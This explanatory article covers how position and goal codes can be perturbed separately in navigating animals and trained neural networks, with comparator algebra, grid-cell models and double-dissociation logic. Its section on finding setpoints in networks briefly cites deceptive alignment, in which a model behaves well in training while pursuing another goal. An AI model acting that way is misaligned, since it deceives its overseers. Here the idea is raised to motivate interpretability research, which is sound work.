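# Perturbing self-position and goal codes separately in navigating animals and artificial agents

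## Position codes, goal codes and the comparison between them

Goal-directed navigation is travel to a particular place, often one that the traveller cannot see when it sets out. Ants, bees, rats, people and some robots do it. In one common account, the navigator keeps separate internal estimates of its own position and the goal's position, and steers to reduce the difference between them. If that is right, it should be possible to disturb either one without affecting the other, and the navigator should then go astray in a predictable way. Neuroscientists have tried this on animals, and more recently AI researchers have tried it on trained neural networks.

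A robot in a dark room has to return to a spot on the floor five metres east of the door. It estimates how far it has travelled by counting the turns of its wheels. If the wheels spin on a rug and the count overestimates the distance by a metre, the robot stops after four metres, when the count reaches five. If the wheels grip but the robot's memory wrongly places the spot at four metres, it also stops after four metres.

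The two robots stand in the same wrong place for different reasons, and either of two tests can tell them apart. If both go on to a second spot, ten metres from the door, the robot with the bad count stops a metre short again, because the error is in its estimate of its own position and stays with it wherever it goes. The robot with the bad memory arrives correctly, because only its record of the first spot was wrong. If instead the lights come on while both are still standing at four metres, the robot with the bad count can measure its distance from the walls and drive the missing metre. The light doesn't help the other robot, because its estimate of its own position was already right.

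The position code is the internal activity that carries an agent's estimate of where it is. In the robot it may be a couple of numbers in memory, and in a brain it is a pattern of firing across many neurons. For an animal that holds a compass bearing, as a fruit fly can, the relevant "position" is an angle, the direction it faces. The goal code is the internal activity that carries the place or direction the agent is trying to reach. Going straight to a goal requires both codes. In *A Computational Model for Spatial Navigation Based on Reference Frames*, the direct strategy works only with a correct goal location and an exact estimate of the agent's own position.

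A comparator takes in both codes and outputs their difference as a steering signal. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a feedback controller as comparing a measured output with a reference value and using the error to choose the next command. A thermostat does this with a single number, the temperature. The stored reference value is called the setpoint, and a goal code that feeds a comparator is a setpoint too. A navigator can reach a place without a comparator, by following a smell or repeating a memorised series of turns, so experiments need to test whether it uses one.

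The robot's wheel-counting is a simple form of path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. *Identifying Core Regions for Path Integration on Medial Entorhinal Cortex* defines it as a function that takes an initial position and information about movement, and returns the position afterwards. Animals get the movement information from their muscles and balance organs, the motor commands they issue, and the way the visual scene streams past. According to *Spatial representations of place cells in darkness are supported by path integration*, the term first referred only to keeping an up-to-date vector that points back to a home base.

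Insects are the classic users of such a home vector. *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* (Lochner, Honerkamp and colleagues, 2024) reviews a model in which the insect stores a copy of its home vector whenever it visits a good feeding site. On a later trip, it can use the difference between the stored copy and its current home vector to find the direct route to the food, even over ground it has never crossed. The current vector is the position code, the stored one is the goal code, and the subtraction is the comparator.

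Errors in path integration accumulate with distance until the agent re-localises, which means correcting its position code from landmarks or other observations. *Navigational Strategies and Their Neural Correlates* describes this in animals as resetting the path integrator to its correct value. Roboticists distinguish small corrections from the harder "kidnapped robot" problem, in which someone picks up the robot and puts it down elsewhere without its sensors registering the move. *The Revisiting Problem in Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2022) calls this a "blind" displacement. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a single best estimate with some spread around it is often enough for ordinary tracking, but a kidnapped robot has to recover from a grossly wrong belief and typically needs a method that can represent several possible locations at once. Experimenters create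 the same problem deliberately when they teleport an agent. Teleporting leaves the position code wrong and the goal code untouched, but only until the agent re-localises, which may happen almost at once if it has a good view of the room.

### World-centred and body-centred coordinates

World-centred (allocentric) coordinates locate things relative to the surroundings, for example five metres east of the door. Body-centred (egocentric) coordinates locate them relative to the navigator, for example three metres ahead and a little to the left. Movement requires egocentric coordinates, because a motor can turn the body left or right but has no command for "east". Allocentric coordinates are better for memory because they stay correct as the robot moves. A robot that remembered twenty places in egocentric coordinates would have to update all twenty vectors after every step or turn.

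For directions, a comparator alone can convert a world-centred goal into a left or right turn. If the goal lies at a compass bearing of 30 degrees and the animal faces 80 degrees, the goal is 50 degrees to the left. If the animal faces 350 degrees, the same goal is 40 degrees to the right. Only the difference between the two bearings specifies which way to turn. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* that, in brains generally, a circuit that suitably compares two angles in a common world-centred frame produces a signal the motor system can use.

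Comparing places takes one more step. Subtracting the position from the goal gives a world-centred vector ("two metres north"), which the navigator then has to rotate by its own heading. *Using Grid Cells for Navigation* (Bush, Barry and colleagues, 2015) models only the subtraction and leaves the rotation to some other part of the brain. A robot with perfect position and goal codes can therefore still drive in a straight line the wrong way if its estimate of its heading is wrong.

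In *Updating an allocentric goal from lateralised egocentric visual memories*, Wystrach, Le Moël and colleagues (2026) assume that animals combine body-centred and world-centred representations, and treat how they do it as an open question. According to *Navigating space and the developing mind*, path integration can run in either frame. One well-known model of rodent navigation, which *Thinking of Oneself as Someone* uses as an example, has a hybrid stage that measures distances from the body and bearings against the world. *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?* argues instead that much of the supposed evidence for world-centred frames fits a body-centred reading equally well. The dispute matters to anyone who perturbs a code, because pushing a position code "one metre" predicts a direction on the floor only if one knows which frame the code is in.

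### Place, grid and heading cells

Three types of neuron recur in this research: place cells, grid cells and heading cells. John O'Keefe found place cells in the rat hippocampus in 1971. Each is active when the animal is at a certain place in a room, and different cells are active at different places. In 2005 May-Britt and Edvard Moser identified grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell is active at many places, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. The Nobel Assembly (2014) honoured all three researchers for finding what it described as an inner GPS. Heading cells, usually called head direction cells in mammals, fire when the head points in a particular direction, wherever the animal is. The fruit fly's counterparts are its EPG or "compass" neurons, in which a single bump of activity moves around a ring-shaped structure as the fly turns.

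Bush and colleagues explain what place cells and grid cells could each contribute to a comparison. With place cells, the animal can move so that its current activity pattern becomes more like the pattern for the goal. This method fails over long distances because the largest known place fields are about ten metres across. Beyond that range, the two patterns have nothing in common, so comparing them doesn't show which way to move.

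Grid cells get round the limit by combining several spacings. They are grouped into modules, and all the cells in a module share one spacing, which ranges across modules from about 25 centimetres to more than three metres. Each module works like a clock hand that goes round once per spacing. If three modules have spacings of 50, 30 and 20 centimetres and the goal is 75 centimetres away, the first two hands end up half a turn on from where they started and the third three quarters of a turn on. Each reading fits many distances, but the only distance under 375 centimetres that fits all three is 75. A brain that holds the hand positions for both "here" and "there" can therefore recover the displacement between them. Bush and colleagues call this the inverse of path integration, which works out a new place from a known place and a movement. Their proposal was theoretical, backed by simulations.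 In several of their models, grid cells represent the animal's own location at one moment and the goal's location at another, so knowing that an experiment disturbed grid cells is not enough to tell which code it disturbed.

### Policies, recurrent networks and probes

In artificial agents, the equivalent of the steering system is a policy, a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in each situation. A learned policy is a neural network trained to collect as much reward as possible over time. Many navigating agents use a recurrent network, in which part of the activity at one moment feeds back in as input at the next. This loop lets the network keep a running total, which path integration requires. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have no such loop. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, propose that a language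 model instead repeatedly works out its goal from its input text and compares it with the progress it finds in the same text.

Engineers know where a conventional robot's position estimate is stored because someone wrote that part of the program. Lochner and colleagues contrast such explicit representations with the latent ones that form inside a network trained to map raw sensor input to actions. Nobody assigns a location to the position code in such a network, which may form a good code spread over thousands of activations, a crude one, or none.

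Researchers usually start the search with a probe, a small model trained to estimate a quantity from the network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, estimates the agent's location as *Wh + b*, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, where *h* is the list of activations at some moment. Researchers fit *W* and *b* on examples where the true location is known. If the estimates stay accurate on new examples, the activations contain information about location.

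An agent's activations may contain its position without the agent ever using it. For example, an agent with a camera might learn to turn towards a red door and walk. Its view depends on where it stands, so a probe could read its location from the activations quite well, even though the policy needs only the direction of the red patch. Similarly, a probe that seems to read out a destination may be reading the turn that the agent is about to make. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) argues that networks pick up properties incidentally, which makes probe accuracy a poor guide to what they rely on. Powerful probes can also compute the quantity themselves from partial information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, therefore recommend simple probes and a control in which the probe has to learn random labels. They write that even a probe that passes this control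 establishes only that the information is present.

To find out whether an agent uses a code, researchers have to change the code and watch the behaviour. In activation patching, for example, they copy activations from one run of a network into another and see whether the output changes accordingly. If it does not, the network may still use the code, because networks often hold the same information in several places and the unedited copies may be enough to produce the original output. Even when an edit produces the expected behaviour, it can do so through an unintended route.

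### Why look for a setpoint in a network

Turning a thermostat's dial from 18 to 22 degrees makes the same machinery heat the room to 22, with no further adjustment. If a trained network holds its goal in a comparable way, anyone who finds the setpoint can see what the system is aiming at and change it, which would be useful for AI safety. Behaviour alone is a weaker guide to a system's goal. Barez and colleagues note that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust against deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training while pursuing something else. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also acknowledges that there is still no established method for attributing goals to an agent.

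A network will also represent many things that are not goals. The robot's map may include a window, and moving the window in that map might slightly change the robot's path or have no effect. Editing the setpoint, the place the robot is heading for, changes its destination from any starting point and around any furniture. The distinction is less clear when a fact determines a goal. A robot with a low battery heads for wherever its map puts the charger, so editing the charger's position redirects it too. But that edit does nothing when the robot is on another errand, whereas editing the setpoint redirects it whatever the errand.

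*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, presents the most ambitious version of the hope. It proposes finding the part of an AI that searches for ways to reach a target, finding the AI's internal concept of what people want it to pursue, and connecting the first to the second. The post acknowledges that choosing the right target would remain unsolved. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) similarly treated a small network's goals as internal and editable.

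Critics in the comments doubt that trained networks contain any such general search. One points to the chess engine Stockfish, which combines search with rules of thumb that are good only for winning. If its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, most of what it has would become useless, so a change of target would not be enough. The post's author replies that some rules of thumb depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal, as in a maze, where straight-line distance is a sensible guide between any two points. By that argument, navigation is about the easiest place to look for a setpoint, because an agent can still use nearly everything else it has learned when its target moves to another spot. If researchers cannot retarget a network even there, the plan looks doubtful for goals that are harder to write down than a pair of coordinates.

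## What a difference-computing controller predicts

The simplest agent with a comparator moves towards its goal at a speed proportional to the distance left:

velocity = *k*(*g* − *p*)

Here *g* is the place that the goal code represents, *p* is the place that the position code represents, and *k* is a positive number, the gain, which sets how quickly the agent responds. On a floor, *g* and *p* are pairs of coordinates, so their difference is an arrow, and the agent moves along it until *p* equals *g*. The true positions of the body and the goal aren't in the equation and affect the movement only through the codes, so an experimenter who shifts a code by a known amount can predict where the agent should stop.

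Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, simulated an insect that steers in this way, with its current and stored home vectors as the two codes. The network supplies only a direction, and every step is ten length units long, so the agent does not slow down as it nears the goal. The fixed step length changes the journey but hardly the endpoint, because any rule that moves the body in the direction of the difference between the codes until that difference is zero leads to the same spot. When the agent gets home and its vector is close to zero, it turns at random, but path integration keeps running and draws it back if it strays. The search therefore centres on the place where the two codes agree, and with a real animal the centre of the search can serve as the endpoint.

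A neural circuit can subtract one vector from another through inhibition. *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* (Le Moël, Stone and colleagues, 2019) models a region of the insect brain that receives compass and visual-motion signals. The simulated insect holds its home vector as a pattern of activity across a row of neurons. A memory neuron inhibits the row's output with the pattern that was present when the insect found food. At the food, the pattern and the inhibition cancel, so the insect gets no steering signal. At the nest, the home vector is zero and only the inhibition remains. The steering neurons then receive the signal they would get if the insect were on the far side of the nest from the food, so its homing behaviour takes it to the food.

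### Shifting one code or both

Suppose a code shift makes the position code read *e* away from the body's true position *x*, so that *p* = *x* + *e*. Suppose also that the goal code reads *d* away from the true goal *G*, so that *g* = *G* + *d*. The agent stops when the codes agree, which gives

*x* = *G* + *d* − *e*

Shifting the goal code by *d* moves the endpoint by +*d*, while shifting the position code by *e* moves it by −*e*. For example, an agent whose position code reads three metres too far north will stop three metres south of its goal. Equal shifts to both codes cancel. The endpoint doesn't depend on the gain, so a slow agent and a fast one should stop at the same place.

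For example, an agent starts at (0,0) with its goal at (10,0), ten metres east. The shift is (0,3), three metres north.

- If only the position code shifts, it reads (0,3) at the start. The arrow to the goal is (10,−3), and the agent stops at (10,−3), where its position code reads (10,0).
- If only the goal code shifts, it reads (10,3), and the agent stops there.
- If both shift, the arrow is (10,3) minus (0,3), which is (10,0), and the agent stops at the true goal.

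The timing of a position shift changes the route but not the endpoint. A shift at the start turns the agent about 17 degrees off the direct line. The same shift halfway along, at (5,0), turns it about 31 degrees, and it still stops at (10,−3). Only *d* − *e* can be inferred from the endpoint of a single trip, so moving the position code three metres south gives the same endpoint as moving the goal code three metres north.

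*Control Theory Tutorial* (Frank, 2018) gives a more general form of this pattern. The output of a feedback loop is a sum of responses to the command, to outside disturbances and to sensor noise, and the command and sensor noise have the same multiplier with opposite signs. In a navigator, the goal code is the command and a shift of the position code is a sensor error, so the opposite signs follow from feedback itself. The multiplier depends on how fast the signal changes. For the controller above, it is 1 for a steady shift and falls towards zero for one that comes and goes quickly.

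A brief disturbance may therefore not change the endpoint. With a gain of 0.2 per step, a three-metre position shift lasting one step pushes the agent 0.6 metres off its line, and the comparator then corrects the deviation. But if the disturbance reaches the path integrator itself, the integrator adds later movements to the wrong value, so the shift outlasts the stimulation.

### The cancellation test

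In a cancellation test, the experimenter shifts both codes by the same amount and checks whether behaviour stays the same. Unchanged behaviour would rule out the explanation that the single shifts merely damage the navigator, because damaging both codes should do more harm than damaging one.

Suppose a rule turns a position *p* and a goal *g* into a movement, and the movement never changes when both inputs shift by the same amount. Shifting both by −*p* makes the position zero and the goal *g* − *p* but leaves the movement the same, so the rule depends only on *g* − *p*. An agent whose movement is unchanged by every such shift, from every starting place, is therefore computing some function of the difference, however it is wired.

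An agent that ignores both codes also passes the cancellation test, so the test is informative only if shifting each code alone moves the endpoint, and the two shifts move it in opposite directions.

### Pushing the body

An experimenter can also move the body by *D* without directly changing either code. If the position code updates to reflect the move, the agent recalculates its arrow from the new place and reaches the goal, so the endpoint shift is zero. If the position code does not update, it has an error of −*D*, just as if the experimenter had shifted it by −*D*, and the endpoint moves by +*D*. In the example, if the agent is pushed by (0,3) at the start and its position code does not update, the arrow stays at (10,0) and the agent stops at (10,3).

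The algebra of feedback shows that an unnoticed push by *D* shifts the rest of the agent's path by *D*, not only its endpoint. In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese use *S* for the fraction of a disturbance that reaches the output and *T* for the multiplier on commands and sensor noise, and derive that *S* + *T* = 1. An unnoticed push combines a disturbance of the body with a sensor error of the same size. These contribute *SD* and *TD* to the output, which always add up to *D*. If the position code registers the push, only the *SD* term remains, and it fades to zero.

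Cruse and Wehner let a simulated bee reach a feeder east of its hive, then carried it north. On release it flew straight west along its old vector and began to search well north of the hive. *Navigation outside of the box* treats the ability to correct course after such a displacement as a requirement for a cognitive map, an internal layout of places that does not depend on where the animal is. In a comparator, such a correction shows only that landmarks can reset the position code.

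### Errors that fade and errors that grow

Re-localisation makes these predictions less distinct, because the position error shrinks while the agent is still walking. If each step removes a fifth of the error, the error halves about every three steps, and an offset of 3 falls to 2.4 after one step and about 0.3 after ten.

If the agent in the example moves one metre per step, it sets off 17 degrees to the south and then curves back. It is farthest from the direct line a little past halfway, at about 0.9 metres, and is about 0.3 metres south of the goal when it draws level with it. The first few steps would show that the agent uses the position code, but an experimenter who looked only at the endpoint might conclude that it does not.

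Re-localisation also spoils cancellation, because the error in the goal code need not fade at the same rate as the error in the position code. After equal shifts of (0,3) to both codes, the agent at first heads for (10,0). Ten steps later the position error is down to 0.3 but the goal error is still 3, so the agent steers for (10,2.7). A cancellation test therefore works best early in the trip, or with the landmarks out of sight.

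An error in one code can also spread to the other. In Cruse and Wehner's model, the agent stores its goal by copying its current vector. If the position code is already wrong when the agent finds the food, the copy contains the same error, and the two errors cancel on the next trip. To perturb position alone, an experimenter has to shift the position code after the agent has stored the goal. Le Moël and colleagues simulated moving an insect on its way home from food, so that its home vector did not match the nest's location when it arrived. A further neuron used this mismatch to adjust the food memory, so an error in the position code on one trip shifted the goal code on the next. With the adjustment at half strength, the insect's next outward trip aimed between the old direction and the new one.

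Other errors grow with distance. If an odometer overcounts by a tenth, the agent stops after 9.1 metres of a 10-metre trip and after 18.2 metres of a 20-metre trip. If the heading code is wrong by 17 degrees, in both steering and path integration, the agent misses a goal 10 metres away by about 3 metres, much like the position shift in the example, but misses a goal 20 metres away by about 6. A true code shift of 3 metres makes the agent miss by 3 metres at any distance. Experimenters can therefore tell a code shift from these errors by varying the length of the trip.

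### Subtraction between grid codes

A comparator that reads grid cells has to subtract one set of phases (the clock-hand readings of the modules) from another and then work out what distance the difference stands for. Measure the phase difference in turns. In a module with spacing *s*, a displacement *D* gives

phase difference + *n* = *D*/*s*

where *n* is the unknown number of whole turns that the hand has gone round. Bush and colleagues solve this by finding whole numbers that put all the modules on one straight line through the origin, when one plots total turns against 1/*s*. The slope of the line is the displacement. For the 75-centimetre goal described earlier, with spacings of 50, 30 and 20 centimetres, the total turns are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.75. Each of these divided by 1/*s* gives 75. On a floor the same method works separately along two axes.

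In one network model, an array of "distance cells" decodes the animal's own location along an axis and another array decodes the goal's. The two arrays' connections to the output cells get stronger in opposite directions, and an experimenter could shift either array alone. In the "linear look-ahead" model, the network simulates moving away from the current place at constant speed until the grid pattern matches the goal's pattern, so planning takes longer for more distant goals.

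Wang, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *REMI*, propose a cruder method that may be easier for a brain. Each module takes the shortest displacement that fits its own phase difference, for example treating 0.6 of a turn forwards as 0.4 of a turn backwards, and the animal moves by the average across modules. If the goal is 12 centimetres ahead, the modules with spacings of 50 and 30 centimetres both give 12, but the 20-centimetre module gives −8, so the animal moves 5.3 centimetres. The remaining 6.7 centimetres are less than half of every module's spacing, so all three modules give 6.7 and the next move reaches the goal. Wang and colleagues show that, with the theoretically best ratio between spacings, every such move brings the animal closer as long as at least one module has a spacing of more than twice the remaining distance. On a floor, at least two modules need to meet this condition.

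To shift a grid code by a chosen distance, an experimenter must move each module by a different fraction of a turn. A shift of 15 centimetres is 0.3 of a turn in the 50-centimetre module, 0.5 in the 30-centimetre module and 0.75 in the 20-centimetre module. Moving every module by a quarter turn instead would shift them by 12.5, 7.5 and 5 centimetres, so no single distance would fit all three. The averaging method would treat this as a shift of 8.3 centimetres. The method of Bush and colleagues would search many whole-number combinations for the best fit and might give a location far away. An erratic result after such an edit would therefore not be evidence against a comparator.

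### The version for angles

When the quantity is a direction, the code wraps round at 360 degrees, and the controller needs a turning rule that wraps too. The usual one is

turning speed = *k* sin(*g* − *h*)

where *g* is the goal angle and *h* is the angle that the heading code represents. The fruit fly has a comparator for these two angles, described by Mussells Pires and colleagues and by Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*.

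The same predictions apply, with the same signs. If the goal is at 30 degrees and the heading code reads 40 degrees too high, the animal settles at a heading of 350 degrees (−10). If the goal code reads 40 degrees too high, it settles at 70. If both read 40 degrees too high, it settles at 30.

A few predictions about heading have no counterpart for position on a floor. The sine of the heading error is zero both at the goal direction and directly opposite it. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* derives the same two resting points from the fly's wiring. The goal direction is stable because small deviations produce turns back towards it, while the opposite direction is unstable. A sudden code shift of exactly 180 degrees therefore produces no turning signal at first, and the direction of the animal's first turn depends on chance. The signal is as strong for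 an error of 150 degrees as for one of 30, and strongest at 90, so the animal's final direction is a better measure of the shift than the strength of its first turn.

### What rival mechanisms predict

Several simpler mechanisms can also take an agent to a place.

A navigator may carry a single vector to the goal ("ten metres east") and subtract each movement from it, without separately recording its own position or the goal's. A homing insect could work like this. In Cruse and Wehner's model, the goal vector for the trip home has zero length, so homing alone cannot show whether a separate goal code exists.

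An animal may replay a fixed sequence of actions instead of using a comparator. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* classes both learned turns and heading for a visible cue as "response" strategies, and reports that normal rats shift from place strategies to response strategies with training. An animal that uses a comparator in its first week may therefore have stopped using it by a late experiment.

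An agent may have learned which action to take at each place, or how valuable each place is, from rewards at one fixed goal. Its policy then has the goal built into its weights and uses a position code but no goal code.

An animal or agent may instead steer towards a target it can see or smell, which animal researchers call beaconing. *Navigational Strategies and Their Neural Correlates* describes beaconing as one of the most basic strategies, and the resulting path is often the shortest possible.

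The table gives the endpoint shift each mechanism predicts. The prediction for the learned map assumes that path integration supplies the position code and that the agent stays on familiar ground.

| Mechanism | Position code shifted by *e* | Goal code shifted by *d* | Both codes shifted equally | Unnoticed push of the body by *D* | Noticed push of the body by *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | −*e* | +*d* | 0 | +*D* | 0 |
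| Single stored vector to the goal | No separate code; shifting the vector by *s* gives +*s* | No separate code; shifting the vector by *s* gives +*s* | Not possible | +*D* | 0, if the push updates the vector |
| Fixed sequence of actions | 0 | 0 | 0 | +*D* | +*D* |
| Learned map from place to action or value | −*e* | No goal code to shift | Not possible; the position shift alone gives −*e* | +*D* | 0 |
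| Steering towards a visible target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In an undisturbed open field, all five mechanisms can take the agent straight from the start to the goal, so a straight path doesn't favor any of them. An unnoticed push rules out only the visible target. A shift of the position code also rules out the fixed sequence, but a learned map responds to it exactly as a comparator does. The map in effect assigns each position a direction that leads to one place, so a shifted code makes the agent take the direction for a position it isn't in. Only the columns that involve the goal code distinguish the learned map from the comparator.

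Those columns are hard to interpret when a researcher finds no goal code to shift, because the agent may have none or the researcher may have searched in the wrong neurons. Behavioural tests that do not require finding the code are therefore a useful supplement.

### Tests that separate them

One such test gives the agent a start and a goal that it has never travelled between. A comparator needs no practice for this, because it subtracts one code from the other whatever their values. Cruse and Wehner's agent learned separate trips from the nest to two feeders, A and B. When it found A empty, it walked directly to B along a route it had never taken. If A is at (10,0) and B is at (10,6) relative to the nest, the agent's position vector at A is (10,0), and switching the goal code to B gives a difference of (0,6), which points from A to B. The agent never subtracts one stored memory from another,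 because its position vector comes from its own movement to A.

An animal with a map might instead recognise A and subtract its remembered position from B's. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by carrying the animal from the nest to A without its noticing. Its current vector would still be zero, so a comparator would send it along (10,6) to the wrong place, (20,6). An animal that recognised A would walk (0,6) and arrive at B.

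*Higher-Order Conditioning in the Spatial Domain* lists four criteria for a truly novel route. The animal must take the route on the first attempt, the animal must not be repeating a rewarded behaviour, no cue paired with the goal may be present, and simple path integration must not explain the choice. The last criterion is meant to isolate cognitive maps. A comparator fed by path integration should meet the first three criteria and fail the fourth. Desert ants do the same in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, where they took new shortcuts between feeding places inside channels that hid the landmarks.

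Novel routes are hard to interpret in practice. In the 1946 Sunburst maze experiment, 56 rats learned a winding path to food and then had to choose among new paths radiating from a platform. Of the 53 that chose, 19 took the path that led towards the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including the original, and found shortcutting above chance in only 17 per cent. Animals more often chose paths next to the one they had learned, or had no preference. The original maze had a lamp behind the food, and in the two human studies that found shortcuts, people were largely following a visual cue. A rat may therefore take the right path by beaconing, or take a wrong one despite a working comparator because its goal code is poor after only five training trials.

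If a wall blocks the direct line to the goal, a bare comparator walks up to it and stays there, because the arrow still points through the wall. In the example, a long wall at *x* = 5 would stop the agent at (5,0). With the position code shifted by (0,3), the agent would slide along the wall and stop at (5,−3).

de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, ran a large version of this test. They built a floor of 10 by 10 removable sections with a hidden goal, and took sections away to block the direct route. Nine rats, 18 people in virtual reality and several kinds of simulated agent faced 25 layouts, with ten trials on each. The "model-free" agents, which had learned only which actions pay off at each place, tended to hang about in one region and often failed when the route first led away from the goal. Agents that planned with an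 internal model chose better routes but had to explore each new layout first. The best match to the rats and people was a "successor representation", a learned prediction of which places tend to follow from each place. It gave the likeliest account of 70 per cent of the human trials and 60 per cent of the rat trials.

Getting stuck at a wall therefore does not distinguish a comparator from a learned map of actions, since both get stuck. An agent that gets past the wall has something more than a comparator, but it may have a comparator as well. Le Moël and colleagues gave their simulated insect a short-range reflex that turns it away from obstacles and bypasses the steering circuit. An agent like that can walk round a small obstacle and still show the full endpoint shift on the other side.

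The cleanest way to distinguish a comparator from a learned map of actions is to change the goal without retraining. According to *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze*, navigation learned through model-free reinforcement does not adapt when the goal or the layout changes. A comparator heads for the new place as soon as the goal code changes.

A network that receives the goal as an input sits between the two. It may have learned a general subtraction or memorised an answer for each combination of place and goal in its training, so it needs to be tested on new combinations. Wang and colleagues tested a recurrent network whose planner receives the current grid pattern and the goal's grid pattern through separate connections. They trained it only on goals reachable within one second, and it then planned paths to goals 10 and 20 seconds away. Even after training on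 just 128 fixed pairs of start and goal, it managed the 10-second trips. This is good evidence that it learned a general rule, although the model cannot avoid boundaries.

A successor representation can also pass the goal-change test, because it stores the reward at each place separately from its predictions about movement. A room with a partition only in its northern half would distinguish it from a comparator. The agent starts in the southern half with a clear path to its goal, and the experimenter shifts both codes north by the same amount, so that the partition lies between the two places the codes now represent. A comparator would still send the agent straight ahead, because the difference between the codes has not changed, whereas a successor representation would send it on a detour as if the partition were in its way.

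## What a double dissociation can prove, and the controls it needs

An experimenter who shifts the position code in one run and the goal code in another is looking for a double dissociation, in which one intervention alters function A but not B, and another alters B but not A. Neuropsychologists have used this pattern since the 1950s to infer how the mind is organised from the effects of brain injuries, and they have argued about what it proves for nearly as long.

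### Teuber's argument

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. He noted that damage to both temporal lobes makes people worse at telling things apart by sight. Finding that the same people can still tell things apart by touch doesn't show that the temporal lobes specialise in vision, because the visual task may be more vulnerable to injury. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who walks normally but cannot run. Both activities depend on the knee, but walking puts less load on it.

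Teuber therefore wanted a second patient, with an injury to a different part of the brain and the opposite problem. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, explains the reasoning roughly as follows.

- Patient A has damaged temporal lobes and fails the visual task, so the visual task depends on an area that includes A's injury.
- Patient B passes the visual task, so that area does not extend to B's injury.
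- B fails the touch task, so touch is not simply the easier of the two, and its easiness cannot explain why A passes it.
- The best remaining explanation is that touch does not depend on the area injured in A. The same steps with the patients exchanged suggest that vision does not depend on the area injured in B.

The argument also holds only if an injury removes parts of the system without adding new ones or reorganising the rest, and if both patients had the same kind of system before they were injured. The second condition is easy to satisfy in a trained network, because a researcher can damage two copies of it.

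Two memory patients show how a double dissociation can count against a model. After surgery on his temporal lobes, patient HM could repeat back six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Patient KF could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new material normally. The leading model of the time held that everything reached long-term memory through the short-term store, so KF's short-term deficit should also have impaired his long-term learning.

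Teuber called double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof". By 1968 Lawrence Weiskrantz had described the inference as logically insufficient, though he later defended it as a useful pragmatic argument.

### How one damaged system can look like two

Tim Shallice showed in 1988 that difficulty alone can also produce some double dissociations. Suppose two tasks draw on one shared resource. Performance on task 1 holds up under moderate damage and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. A patient with moderate damage might score 95 on task 1 and 70 on task 2, while a patient with severe damage might score 5 and 20. Each patient does better on a different task, but the first outscores the second on both, and different amounts of damage to one resource explain all four scores. Shallice called this a resource artefact.

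His remedy was to compare the patients on each task. If A beats B on task 1 and B beats A on task 2, differences in a single resource cannot explain both results, provided that having more of it never makes either task harder.

Even a pattern that passes this test may not indicate two systems. Shallice gives the example of two patients with blind patches in different parts of the visual field. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other has the reverse pattern, yet nobody would say that the cells for 9 and 15 degrees belong to different systems. Similarly, an experimenter could silence the place cells for the northern half of a room in one rat and for the southern half in another. The rats would fail on different trips, but both would have lost part of the same position code.

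### Damaged networks without modules

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, raised a stronger objection by damaging a neural network that had learned to turn the spelling of 40 words into their meanings. A direct pathway produced a rough guess at the meaning and a "clean-up" circuit refined it, and both took part in reading every word. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they benefited more from the clean-up. Removing 20 per cent of the direct connections mainly damaged the reading of abstract words, and removing 70 per cent of the clean-up connections mainly damaged the reading of concrete words. Patients show the same pair of patterns. One read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones, and another read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete ones.

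Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two damage sites contribute to different degrees to the two kinds of word, so damaging them has opposite effects. He also warns that in a small network, a single unit can matter so much that it acts as a module by itself, and removing units at random then produces dissociations in any direction. In his simulations, these dissociations disappeared as the networks grew, but sometimes only with tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

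Malharin and colleagues tried a simpler network, with letter units connected directly to units for meaning. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. When they damaged only the connections from letters to meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to a single set of connections therefore produced a double dissociation. However, their criterion was loose. They counted any copy whose error was larger for one kind of word than the other, and a hundred copies that vary around an average will often include a few that reverse the average pattern.

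*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) generalizes from this scatter, arguing that apparent double dissociations in a single-mechanism network are the expected tails of a bell curve. Davies reports a later study in which Plunkett and Bandelow damaged 13,720 copies of a network that had learned plurals and past tenses, removing a random one per cent of the connections from each. By a strict definition of dissociation, 126 copies kept the regular verbs and lost the irregular ones, and one copy did the reverse.

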